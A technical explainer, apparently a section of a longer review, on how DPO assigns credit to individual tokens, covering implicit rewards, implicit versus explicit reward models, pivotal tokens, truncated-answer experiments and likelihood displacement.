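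Even at the optimum, the log-ratios do not show which token received the immediate reward. If "in" received an immediate reward of 1 and the rest of the answer received none, the implicit reward for "in" would still be +0.38. Rafailov and colleagues proved that rearranging reward over time in this way changes neither the best policy nor the predicted preferences, and that the log-ratio form can represent any token-level reward up to such a rearrangement.

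### Whose reward the log-ratios add up to

Rewards and Q-values correspond one to one, so every language model, even a badly trained one, is the best policy for some token-level reward. That reward may differ from the true one, and Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the training data determine how closely the learned credit matches the true reward.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, made this precise with an identity that holds at any stage of training. Take the first $t$ tokens of a completion and add up their implicit rewards. The sum is

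$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta},$$

where the average runs over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the text. The proof is short. Inside the average, $e^{\hat r_\theta/\beta}$ is the ratio of the policy's probability for the whole text to the reference model's. The reference probabilities of the continuations cancel, the policy's probabilities for them sum to one, and only the ratio for the first $t$ tokens remains.

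The right-hand side is a soft average that lies between the plain average and the maximum. In the basil example, where the plain average reward is 0.5 and the maximum is 1, the soft average is 0.62 with a beta of 1 and 0.93 with a beta of 0.1.

So the running total of a model's log-ratios always forecasts the model's own implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta$. If training has taught the model to reward length or a stock phrase, the tokens will consistently receive credit for those features. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the credit tracks quality.

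### The job-offer summary and beam search

Rafailov and colleagues gave two pieces of evidence, both from Pythia 2.8B, a small open model they trained with DPO on the Reddit summarization data.

In the first test, the researchers took a correct summary of a post about a job interview. The post's writer had named a salary range of 38,000 to 45,000, received an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level position, and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers changed the offer to 250,000 and the position to management, then colored each token by its implicit reward. The altered tokens stood out, while the others kept similar values. The second error stood out even though it followed the first, which the researchers took as a promising sign that the model can combine lessons from different examples.

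They described this evidence as qualitative and called for a large-scale study. The two summaries are almost identical, so nearly every token has a counterpart to compare it with, which is rarely true of the two completions in an ordinary preference pair. However, the model learned from ordinary pairs, so the example suggests that such pairs can teach a model to assign some credit locally. The errors were also easy to notice. For example, an offer of 250,000 clashes with the range given a few words earlier. There is also no control in which an equally surprising but correct word replaces the error.

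*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) repeated the idea with more systematic word swaps. It compared the log-probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B with and without a user profile in the prompt, and found the differences concentrated on words related to the profile. Because the two distributions came from different prompts, the result is about prompting and doesn't establish what a model learns from DPO.

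The second piece of evidence comes from beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step instead of just one. At the optimum, the rewards and values along a partial text add up to its log-probability times beta, plus a constant for the prompt. Searching for probable text should therefore be the same as searching for text with a high total of reward and future value. On 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, using five beams instead of one raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%.

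With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. Rafailov and colleagues interpreted this as over-optimization, meaning the search had found text with a high learned reward but poor quality. Beam search was a common way to improve summaries before preference training existed, so the gain at five beams is weak evidence that the log-ratios assign credit to the right tokens.

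### Scoring unfinished answers

A more direct test is to score a completion before it ends. If token log-ratios track changes in expected quality, summing them over the first half of each of two completions should help predict which one people prefer. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, ran this test on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same public preference pairs. Some were ordinary reward models, which output a score directly, while others were trained with a DPO-style loss and scored completions by their log-ratios.

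On half-finished answers, the log-ratios scored the better answer higher 74–80% of the time, compared with 48–60% for the ordinary reward models, which were often no better than chance. On complete answers, the ordinary models did better, at 84–94% compared with 78–84% for the log-ratios. The result for half-finished answers supports the defence, but the ordinary models were a weak baseline there because their training uses only the score at the last token. When Nikulkov trained reward models to predict their final score at every token, the largest reached 88.9% at the halfway point. The log-ratio models stopped improving at about 4 billion parameters.

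The sum of log-ratios over half an answer can be informative without showing which token was wrong. ProcessBench tests more directly whether a scorer can locate errors. The scorer must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognize that there is none. Nikulkov reports that an 8-billion-parameter model that scored steps by DPO log-ratios averaged 43.2 out of 100, with 72.1 on grade-school problems but below 30 on the two sets of olympiad-level problems. A model of similar size trained on labels for individual steps averaged 73.5, although two other step-trained models scored below 30. DPO log-ratios can thus locate some errors without step labels, but much less reliably on hard problems, where the errors are presumably subtler.

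Yuan and colleagues built the model tested on ProcessBench to choose among sampled solutions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, summed the log-ratios within each step of a new solution, and rated the solution by its lowest-scoring step. Choosing by this rating gave a correct answer 50.4% of the time on average across the three models that wrote the candidate solutions, compared with about 39% for a single sampled answer. Choosing with a scorer trained on automatically generated step labels, which took far more computation to produce, gave 47.8%. Choosing by Llama's raw log-probabilities, with no further training, already gave 45.8%.

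However, after DPO training, the model's accuracy when solving the problems itself fell from 45.2% to 25.8%. Every policy is the optimum for its own implicit reward, so the model's solutions had high log-ratios on average even though more of them were wrong. The credit it assigned to tokens was useful on solutions that other models had written but misleading on its own.

*Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the credit each token receives changes during training. In one run, the ranking of tokens by the size of their implicit reward gradually approached the final ranking, but the top 20% at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the final top 20%. A method that picks out important tokens at an early checkpoint would therefore select many that are not in the final top 20%.

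### Implicit and explicit reward models

Nikulkov's results on complete answers fit a pattern that several groups had already reported. Researchers call a model that scores answers by its log-ratios an implicit reward model, and one that outputs a score directly an explicit reward model. The two can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss, so that they differ only in how they compute the score. In the explicit model, the network turns the whole answer into a long list of numbers, called its hidden representation, and an added layer computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers, using learned weights. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked why this small difference affects accuracy on new data.

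Their simplest experiment used statements that a model could agree or disagree with. The researchers wrote eight answers and labeled the four that agreed as chosen and the four that disagreed as rejected. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small language models. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly, even on new statements. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer disagreement when the wording was new.

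Razin and colleagues traced this to the way one training step changes the score of an answer outside the training data. For an explicit model, the change depends on how similar the hidden representations are, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. For an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the tokens themselves match. To simplify the analysis, suppose that the hidden representations stay fixed and only the final layer, which turns them into logits, learns. When training raises the log-probability of a token $v$ in one context, the effect on a token $k$ in another context is proportional to the similarity of the two contexts times

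$$\rho = \mathbb{1}(k = v) - p_v(k) - p_k(v) + \sum_j p_v(j)\, p_k(j),$$

where $p_v$ and $p_k$ are the model's next-token distributions in the contexts of $v$ and $k$.

Suppose both contexts are the start of an answer, where the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.4 and one other word 0.1. The last term is then 0.42. If training raises "Yes", the factor is +0.42 for "Yes" and −0.48 for "Sure". Training on one word lowers the other, even though they mean the same thing, because their probabilities are part of a fixed total. Training against the rejected completion has the opposite effect and can raise the scores of answers with a similar meaning but different wording.

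When answers are one token long and the hidden representations are fixed, a theorem shows that the implicit rewards of two answers absent from training stay equal, so the implicit reward model ranks them no better than chance. This is because, as shown earlier, the loss at the branch point acts only on the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens. Under the same conditions, an explicit reward model can rank the two answers correctly if the hidden representations separate good answers from bad ones.

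Razin and colleagues then tested six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on realistic data. They trained one set of reward models on UltraFeedback and another on RewardMATH, a collection of math solutions. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind of answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
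| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind of answers | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Math solutions from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit models did worst against explicit models when the task stayed the same but the wording changed. However, implicit models trained on general chat did better than explicit ones on math and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this advantage, but they expect that other factors also affect generalization.

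Razin and colleagues considered three other explanations for the implicit models' lower accuracy. One is that an implicit model has a harder task, because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* supports this view, and also attributes the lower accuracy to large vocabularies with many rare tokens. But Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them. It can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so a probability that starts out negligible can stay negligible.

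They confirmed this with a puzzle that asks for a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to its start. A correct route is hard to find but easy to check. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it never produced a correct route. This shows that a model can recognize correct answers accurately even when it has difficulty writing them, though that difficulty could still reduce accuracy on other tasks.

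The remaining explanations were that the implicit model does worse because it includes scores from the middle of an answer, or because it subtracts the reference log-probabilities. But the difference persisted when the researchers trained explicit models on the representations of all intermediate tokens, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit models.

More recent comparisons also generally find that implicit rewards are less accurate than explicit reward models. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly in 55.4% of pairs, against 62–70% for four explicit models. Those models had different training data, so this comparison is less controlled. In Nikulkov's controlled runs, the effect depended on model size. On RewardBench 2, the implicit model scored 35.5 against the explicit model's 22.4 at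 0.6 billion parameters, but 52.0 against 73.4 at 32 billion.

These studies score whole answers, but they are relevant to token credit because an implicit score is a sum of token terms. If a paraphrase can reverse the sum, the terms partly reflect which words appeared in the chosen answers, which may not be what made those answers better.

### Wrong rankings that DPO leaves in place

The theory assumes an optimum that real training may not reach. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen completion a higher raw probability than the rejected one. Implicit reward accuracy compares log-ratios instead. They consider the raw ranking more important in practice because a model generates text from its raw probabilities.

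Most of the preference-trained models tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. In Pythia 2.8B, one of three models trained with DPO on HH-RLHF, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly by the time validation loss reached its lowest point. The loss kept falling mainly because the margin grew on pairs already in the right order.

Their theorem explains how this can happen. Let $c$ be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected completion minus its log-probability for the chosen one, so that a positive $c$ means a wrong ranking. The policy ranks the pair correctly only if its margin is at least $\beta c$, which means that the loss on the pair must fall to

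$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

or lower. In the earlier example with reference log-probabilities of −40 and −35, $c$ is 5. With a beta of 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.47. If $c$ is 50, which is plausible for long answers, the loss must fall below 0.007. Training can reduce the average loss a great deal without reaching that level on such a pair.

Part of this is by design, since the KL penalty exists to keep the policy near the reference model. Chen and colleagues calculated what perfect optimization would do. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the chosen completion, then

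$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If three in four people prefer the chosen completion and beta is 0.1, the log-odds at the exact optimum differ from the reference model's by about 11. This shift corrects a wrong ranking when $c$ is 5, but not when $c$ is 50. The trained model can therefore rank the two completions wrongly by raw probability and still credit their tokens correctly, because credit is measured by the change from the reference model.

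On one dataset with several human ratings per pair, four well-known models were far from the optimum at which the Q-value result gives each log-ratio its meaning. Their ranking accuracies were 40–42%, or 53–54% after the researchers adjusted for length. Perfect optimization would have given a median of 93–99% over a range of betas, without that adjustment. The ideal figures are approximate, but the gap is still large. The formula has no finite answer when all raters agree, so in those cases the researchers had to set the share of raters who agreed slightly below one.

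The theorem also helps explain why ranking accuracy rose in Liu and colleagues' tests when they reduced beta. At a beta of 0.005, the loss on a pair with a $c$ of 50 only has to fall to 0.58 for the policy to rank the pair correctly. Like Liu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that better ranking did not always bring better answers. Early in training, ranking accuracy and the policy's win rate rose together. Once the policy had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

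## Why completions that diverge early give a weak signal

In theory, DPO can give each token the right credit even when two completions share only the prompt. But in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, on Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter language model, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) wrote that comparing the next-token log-probabilities of two texts "is not very meaningful" when the texts deviate substantially from each other. They argued that the signal should come from the first tokens after the texts diverge. They presented this as intuition, without a derivation or a direct test.

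Early divergence seems to weaken the signal because each later token follows text that the other completion lacks, and so has no direct alternative there. Only a few tokens decide whether an answer succeeds, but DPO gives every token the same coefficient, so most of the changes it makes probably have little to do with why one answer was better.

The different contexts and the equal coefficients follow from the loss, but the premise that few tokens matter is an empirical claim about language models. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes something similar for text in general. Under its hypothesis, most of the tokens a model is likely to sample would change only surface features, but swapping certain single tokens for a probable alternative would redirect everything that follows. For example, a story could take a different course depending on whether it mentions a "hotel"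 or a "spaceship".

### A helpful token and a harmful one

Abdin and colleagues took GPT-4o's solution to a competition problem from the MATH benchmark and estimated the chance of a correct final answer after each token, using 529 independent continuations. The chance was 31% at the start. A few tokens, which they called pivotal, changed it by 20 percentage points or more. The word "negative" made a correct answer likely, and a later "(a)" put it at risk again.

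Suppose a DPO dataset contains this solution as a chosen completion, and the policy gives its tokens the same probabilities as GPT-4o did. The push on a token's logits is proportional to $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability.

| Token | Effect on success | Probability | Most likely alternative | Push, $2(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | Raises it | 0.31 | product (0.66) | 1.38 |
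| (a) | Lowers it | 0.12 | (b) (0.88) | 1.76 |

DPO pushes both tokens up, and it pushes the harmful one about 28% harder. The solution also contains many non-pivotal tokens with probabilities far below 0.31. Each gets a stronger push than "negative", and Abdin and colleagues describe the result as noise that dilutes the signal from the pivotal token.

### How the ideal margin divides

The Q-function result makes it possible to say how much of the signal should come from the branch point. Suppose that only the last token of a completion receives a reward. The ideal implicit reward of every earlier token is then the change in value that it causes. Write $s_c$ and $s_r$ for the states just after the chosen and rejected branch tokens, and $R_c$ and $R_r$ for the final rewards. Both branch tokens start from the same state, so the value of that state cancels. In each tail, the changes in value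 add up to the final reward minus the value of the branch. The ideal margin is therefore

$$R_c - R_r = \underbrace{V^*(s_c) - V^*(s_r)}_{\text{branch point}} + \underbrace{R_c - V^*(s_c)}_{\text{chosen tail}} - \underbrace{\big(R_r - V^*(s_r)\big)}_{\text{rejected tail}}.$$

The choice of token at the point where two completions diverge should get credit for the difference in expected quality between the two branches. The later tokens in each completion should get credit for the difference between that completion's actual quality and the quality expected when it branched.

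Suppose that the chosen solution to an algebra problem begins with "Factor" and is correct, while the rejected one begins with "Expand" and is wrong. The reference model solves the problem 60% of the time after "Factor" and 40% of the time after "Expand". The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a beta of 1, the value is 0.709 after "Factor" and 0.523 after "Expand". The ideal margin between the two solutions is 1. The differing first words account for 0.185 of it, the rest of the chosen solution for 0.291, and the rest of the rejected solution for 0.523.

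With a beta of 0.1, the branch point accounts for only 0.041 and the rejected tail for 0.908. When beta is small, the value of a branch stays close to the best possible outcome as long as success remains reasonably likely, so most of the blame belongs to the later steps that made the rejected solution fail.

So the signal should come entirely from the first tokens after two texts diverge only if those tokens settle the outcome, as "in" and "cold" did in the basil example. If the first difference is a choice between synonyms, the two branches have equal value, and none of the signal should come from that choice.

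When two completions diverge early, the preference label doesn't show how much each token should contribute to the margin between them. An average UltraFeedback pair that branches at its first token has about 500 token terms. The label constrains only their sum, so many ways of dividing the credit among the tokens fit it equally well.

### Noise in the tails

A simple calculation shows how easily the tails can hide a real difference at the branch point. In the basil example, the branch point contributed 0.693 to the difference between the two log-ratios. Suppose that each completion now has a tail of 100 tokens, and that training has changed the log-probability of each tail token by an independent random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Together, the tails contribute an amount with a standard deviation of

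$$0.1 \times \sqrt{200} \approx 1.41.$$

The noise is about twice the size of the signal. If the noise is normally distributed, the total is positive only 69% of the time, although the branch point always favors the chosen completion. With 1,000 tail tokens on each side, the standard deviation is 4.47 and the total is positive 56% of the time.

Noise from the tail tokens has only a modest effect on the pair weight. With a beta of 0.1 and 100 tail tokens on each side, one standard deviation of noise moves the weight from 0.48, its value from the branch point alone, to 0.45 or 0.52. The effect on the gradient is larger, because every tail token adds its own update to the shared parameters, whether or not it affected the quality of the answer.

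If the same choice recurs in $n$ pairs with unrelated tails, the noise from the tails is independent, and the standard deviation of its average falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In this simple model, the number of pairs needed to bring the noise down to half the signal grows in proportion to the length of the tails, from about 17 pairs for tails of 100 tokens to about 167 for tails of 1,000.

Differences that recur throughout a dataset don't average out. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, paired answers from Gemma 2 9B with answers from Mistral 7B, a weaker model. In one version of the dataset, they always labeled the Gemma answer as chosen. The Gemma answers contained more emojis, among other differences in style, and the trained models' output showed these differences too. Llama 3.2 1B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, fell from 14.2% to 10.3%. When a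 reward model labeled the same pairs, the win rate rose to 20.0%. The paired answers differed just as much in both versions, so the harm came from labels that depended more on an answer's source than on its quality.

### Experiments with truncated answers

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on where preference data carry their signal. They truncated both completions in each pair, keeping the first quarter to half of the tokens, and trained on what remained. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as judge. They also trained ordinary reward models on four datasets and tested their accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of labeled pairs. Humans wrote the answers in one of the datasets, SHP, so they could check that the pattern was not limited to machine-written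 text.

| Share of each answer kept | DPO win rate | Reward model, Skywork | Reward model, UltraFeedback | Reward model, RLHFlow | Reward model, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.9% | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% | 70.1% |
| 50% | 25.2% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 70.6% |
| 40% | 24.9% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 69.9% |
| 33% | 23.5% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% | 68.8% |
| 25% | 21.1% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% | 67.1% |

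Before DPO, the model's win rate was 21.5%. Training on full answers added about 3.5 points, and training on only the first half of each answer added slightly more, so the second half contributed nothing measurable to this score. Training on only a quarter of each answer produced no gain.

The value split helps explain this result. When training uses only the first part of each answer, the ideal margin becomes the difference between the values of two unfinished texts. The tokens after the cut no longer add noise to the gradient, but the labels still reflect the complete answers, so anything important after the cut makes them less reliable. In these datasets, the two effects roughly balanced at about half the length.

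This supports the idea that earlier text matters more, but it does not show that the first few tokens after the branch point are enough. The reward model trained on a quarter of each answer lost ten points of accuracy, even though a quarter of an average UltraFeedback answer is about 60 tokens. In a separate test on UltraFeedback's own labels, reward models trained on the first tenth of each answer averaged 70.5%, compared with 88% for full answers. The first 25 or so tokens thus provided more than half, but not all, of the advantage over guessing.

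The overall scores also combine opposite changes in chat and reasoning. When Qi and colleagues kept half of each Skywork answer, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 77.7%. When they kept only a quarter, chat accuracy fell to 59.8%. The later text seems to have helped with judging chat but distracted from judging reasoning, though they don't establish why.

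Qi and colleagues also found that a finished DPO model's next-token distribution differed most from the reference model's at the start of an answer, and that the difference shrank as the answer went on. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* reported the same pattern and used it to justify giving later tokens less weight. Qi and colleagues then generated the opening of each answer with the DPO model and the rest with the reference model. For a given KL divergence from the reference model, these answers scored higher on a reward model than answers generated by blending the two models' probabilities throughout. Much of DPO's effect on the model was therefore in how it began its answers.

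Qi and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for these results. DPO may have trouble learning from later tokens even when those tokens contain useful information. If so, removing them would do little harm, and training would mainly change the start of the model's completions. This explanation applies less to the results for ordinary reward models, because those models score the answer as a whole. Qi and colleagues also warn that training on truncated answers may improve benchmark scores while moving the model further from what people value.

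### Whether more data can average the noise away

One objection to the phi-4 argument is that it considers a single pair, while DPO trains on many thousands. Suppose that solutions that reach this point succeed 50% of the time after the harmful "(a)" and 80% after "(b)". With the probabilities in the example, "(a)" appears in 8% of the correct solutions and 25% of the incorrect ones. DPO raises its probability in a few chosen completions and lowers it in many more rejected ones, so overall it discourages "(a)" without anyone having to identify the token.

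Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, gave this objection a theoretical basis. They compared learning from the total reward of each sequence with learning from the reward of every step. Under standard conditions on the data, totals alone cost at most polynomially more as sequences get longer, so the disadvantage does not grow exponentially. For DPO, they bounded how far the trained policy falls short of the best one on the KL-penalized objective:

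$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim H^{3/2}\, V_{\max}\, e^{2V_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $V_{\max}$ the limit on the total reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies, $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails and $n$ the number of pairs. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage and is the largest factor by which a candidate policy is more likely than the data-collecting policy to reach a given state and take a given action there. If $C$ and the other quantities stay fixed, the number of pairs needed grows with the cube of $H$.

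The proof relies on sequences that pass through the same states. For example, suppose a traveler can take either of two buses to a station and then either of two trains, and records only the total time of each journey. After trying every combination, the traveler can tell which bus is faster, because both buses lead to the same trains.

In text, each state contains all the tokens written so far, so two completions that have diverged can never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues point out that $C$ then essentially becomes the coverage of whole completions, which can grow exponentially with length. For example, a policy that raises the log-probability of each token in a 200-token completion by 0.05 makes that completion about 22,000 times more likely. The bound is therefore reassuring mainly in settings such as robotics, where different paths can lead to the same position.

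A neural network can still transfer what it learns between similar contexts. The averaging of "(a)" depends on this because few solutions in a dataset will contain exactly the same words before that token. The network must treat many differently worded solutions as having reached the same kind of choice.

Even with good transfer, a final label may contain little information about an early choice. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, modeled a process in which each step blurs the difference between good and bad choices at earlier steps. If each step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of the signal, at most $\eta^k$ remains after $k$ steps, and the number of outcomes needed to judge the early step grows exponentially with $k$. In an example of a factory process with $\eta = 0.85$, 10,000 test results are enough to judge steps up to about 47 places before the end. By the same formula, a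 step 100 places before the end would require about 57 million.

How much a preference label reveals about an early choice depends on what follows that choice. Qi and colleagues use the example of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. One answer gives the right number in its first sentence, the other gives the wrong one, and the rest of each answer supports the number already given. The early difference persists to the end, so the label is very informative about it. In a long solution, where the model can recover from a poor start or make mistakes after a good one, the final result is much less informative about the opening.

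An experiment on mathematics problems suggests that more data does not quickly make up for less detailed labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained on labels for individual steps with reward models trained on one label per solution. The training data ranged from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, and each model chose the best of 500 new solutions. The models trained on step labels did significantly better at every amount of data. These were explicit reward models, so the experiment compares the labels but doesn't show how efficiently DPO uses them.

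### Qualities that belong in the tails

In the noise calculation, the tail tokens had no bearing on quality, but for some preferences they contain most of the evidence. If people prefer a warmer tone, for instance, many words in the chosen completion may each contribute a little to it. Suppose the right shift is 0.02 upward for every chosen token and 0.02 downward for every rejected one, with the same random noise as before. With 10 tokens on each side, the shifts add up to 0.4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.45. With 100 tokens on each side, the shifts add up to 4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.41. The signal grows in proportion to the length, while the noise grows with its square root, so long tails make this kind of preference easier to learn.

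A tail can also contain an error that comes late in an answer. A solution may be correct for 300 tokens and then contain an arithmetic error. The ideal log-ratios would penalize that error, however early the two solutions diverged. In the altered job-offer summary, the model of Rafailov and colleagues marked a second error after the first, which suggests that DPO can sometimes do this. A method that considered only the first tokens after the branch point would miss the late error. In the UltraFeedback test by Qi and colleagues, accuracy in judging how well an answer followed instructions fell from 91% with full answers to 74% with the first fifth, presumably because a reader often has to see most of an answer to know whether it did everything the user asked.

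Two completions may first differ only in wording. *ChainPrune* (2026), a study of redundancy in long reasoning, includes two solutions to the equation $3^{x^2+4x+4} = 9^{x+2}$. The chosen one begins "Alright, so I have this equation to solve", and the rejected one begins "To solve the equation". They diverge at the first word, but both take the same mathematical approach of expressing the two sides with the same base. At that first position, DPO raises the logit of "Alright" and lowers the logit of "To" by the same amount. Training on the opening tokens alone would teach the model to begin more conversationally.

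A difference that looks unimportant to a person can change how likely a model is to answer correctly. When Abdin and colleagues searched phi-4's training problems for pivotal tokens, many were choices between valid approaches. In one equation, multiplying both sides by each denominator separately was as correct as cross-multiplying, but the model was more reliable when it cross-multiplied. The position of a difference is therefore a poor guide to its importance, which has to be estimated from how often each alternative leads to a correct answer.

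### What models learn from very different answers

DPO often works even on pairs that have little in common, so comparing very different texts is not meaningless. Huang and Goyal trained Llama 2 7B Chat on pairs of its own answers, labeled by a reward model. The two answers in a pair differed by an average of 427 token insertions, deletions or replacements. The model's AlpacaEval win rate still rose from 12.6% to 22.4%.

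Abdin and colleagues found a similar result when they tested a version of phi-4 trained only on about 850,000 full-length pairs, with answers from phi-4 and two versions of GPT-4. Its score on ArenaHard, where GPT-4 judges answers to difficult requests, rose from 56.7 to 69.8, but its score on MATH rose only from 77.1 to 77.6. One would expect a larger gain on ArenaHard in any case, since GPT-4o labeled the pairs partly for style and detail. But the contrast also fits the calculations above, in which DPO learns a quality that is spread over many tokens more easily than the importance of one decisive token.

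Greater similarity between the two answers appears to help. Huang and Goyal built datasets with varying distances between answers and compared the improvements that DPO produced. Improvement correlated at −0.51 with the number of token edits, −0.55 with the difference between the answers' log-probabilities under the reference model, and 0.43 with the gap in reward. The reward gap divided by the two distances had the strongest correlation, at 0.59. The distances also varied with which model had written the answers, so part of the correlation may reflect the model. Taken at face value, the number of edits accounts for about a quarter of the variance in improvement.

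Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, argue that neither similarity nor contrast is the right goal in itself. They assume that the chosen answers come from the reference model and ask which distribution of rejected answers would lead DPO to a desired policy $\pi^*$. In terms of the desired policy's log-ratio $h_{\pi^*}$, their solution is

$$\log \pi_{\text{rejected}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \text{constant},$$

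where the constant makes the probabilities sum to one. With a beta of 1, an answer that the desired policy would write twice as often as the reference model should have half its usual weight among the rejected answers. The condition concerns how often each answer appears, and two answers in a pair may be as different as they like. However, the proof assumes a dataset large enough to cover the space of possible texts, which no collection of long answers can do.

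The comparison is therefore still meaningful, but a pair that diverges early is noisy evidence about which tokens made one answer better. A model may need a great many such pairs to learn what it could learn from one well-matched pair. The problem is worst when a few decisive tokens lie among hundreds of neutral ones, as in mathematics, and mildest when the preferred quality is present throughout the text.

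## Why the chosen completion can become less likely

Completions that diverge early give DPO a noisy signal, but completions that are too similar can cause a different failure, in which training lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected completion. The loss can still fall when this happens because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when the preference loss has fallen but the average log-probability of the chosen completions is lower than before training.

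The probabilities of all possible completions sum to one, so if both completions in a pair become less likely, others must become more likely. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those others are as good as the chosen completion, for example because they have a similar meaning, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they have the opposite meaning.

The chosen completion's likelihood can rise before it falls. *ACPO* (2026) trained models that take both images and text as input, and found that the chosen completions' implicit reward under DPO rose at first, then dropped markedly after about 1,000 steps.

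### Shared parameters link the two completions

If every context had its own logits and training could set them freely, no part of the chosen completion would lose probability, so displacement would not happen. As calculated earlier, the chosen branch token's log-probability would change in proportion to $1 - p_c + p_r$, where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected branch tokens, and this quantity is never negative. The shared prefix would keep its probability because its terms cancel. In the chosen tail, training would only raise the probabilities of the observed tokens, because the rejected completion contains none of those contexts.

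In a real network, the same parameters produce the logits in every context, so an update meant for one completion also changes the other. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. With $g_c$ and $g_r$ again standing for the gradients of the two completions' log-probabilities, one small DPO step changes those log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_c\|^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \|g_r\|^2\big).$$

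The constant $C$ is the step size times $\beta w$. The inner product $\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$ multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. It is large and positive when the same parameter changes would raise both log-probabilities. The chosen completion becomes less likely if

$$\langle g_c, g_r\rangle > \|g_c\|^2.$$

Suppose the squared length of the gradient is 4 for the chosen completion and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product of the two gradients is 5. In units of $C$, the chosen log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one by 4. The difference grows by 3, so the loss decreases. In this approximation the difference always grows, because it changes by $C\|g_c - g_r\|^2$.

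If the inner product exceeds $\|g_r\|^2$ instead, both completions become more likely. Yuan and colleagues saw this late in training with Mistral 7B on the Reddit summaries, but both log-probabilities fell for Llama 3 8B. A joint rise is a problem when training is meant to suppress unsafe answers. A joint fall seems to be more common, because the rejected completion often has the larger gradient. This fits the earlier result that the gradient on a token's logits grows as the token becomes less likely.

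### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues observed in 2024 that the chosen completion tended to lose probability when the two completions were only a few edits apart. Yuan and colleagues analyzed the simplest such case, in which the completions differ only in one token in the middle. They assumed that the policy gives the later tokens higher probabilities in the chosen completion than in the rejected one. Their calculation in effect uses the same logits for both contexts at each later position.

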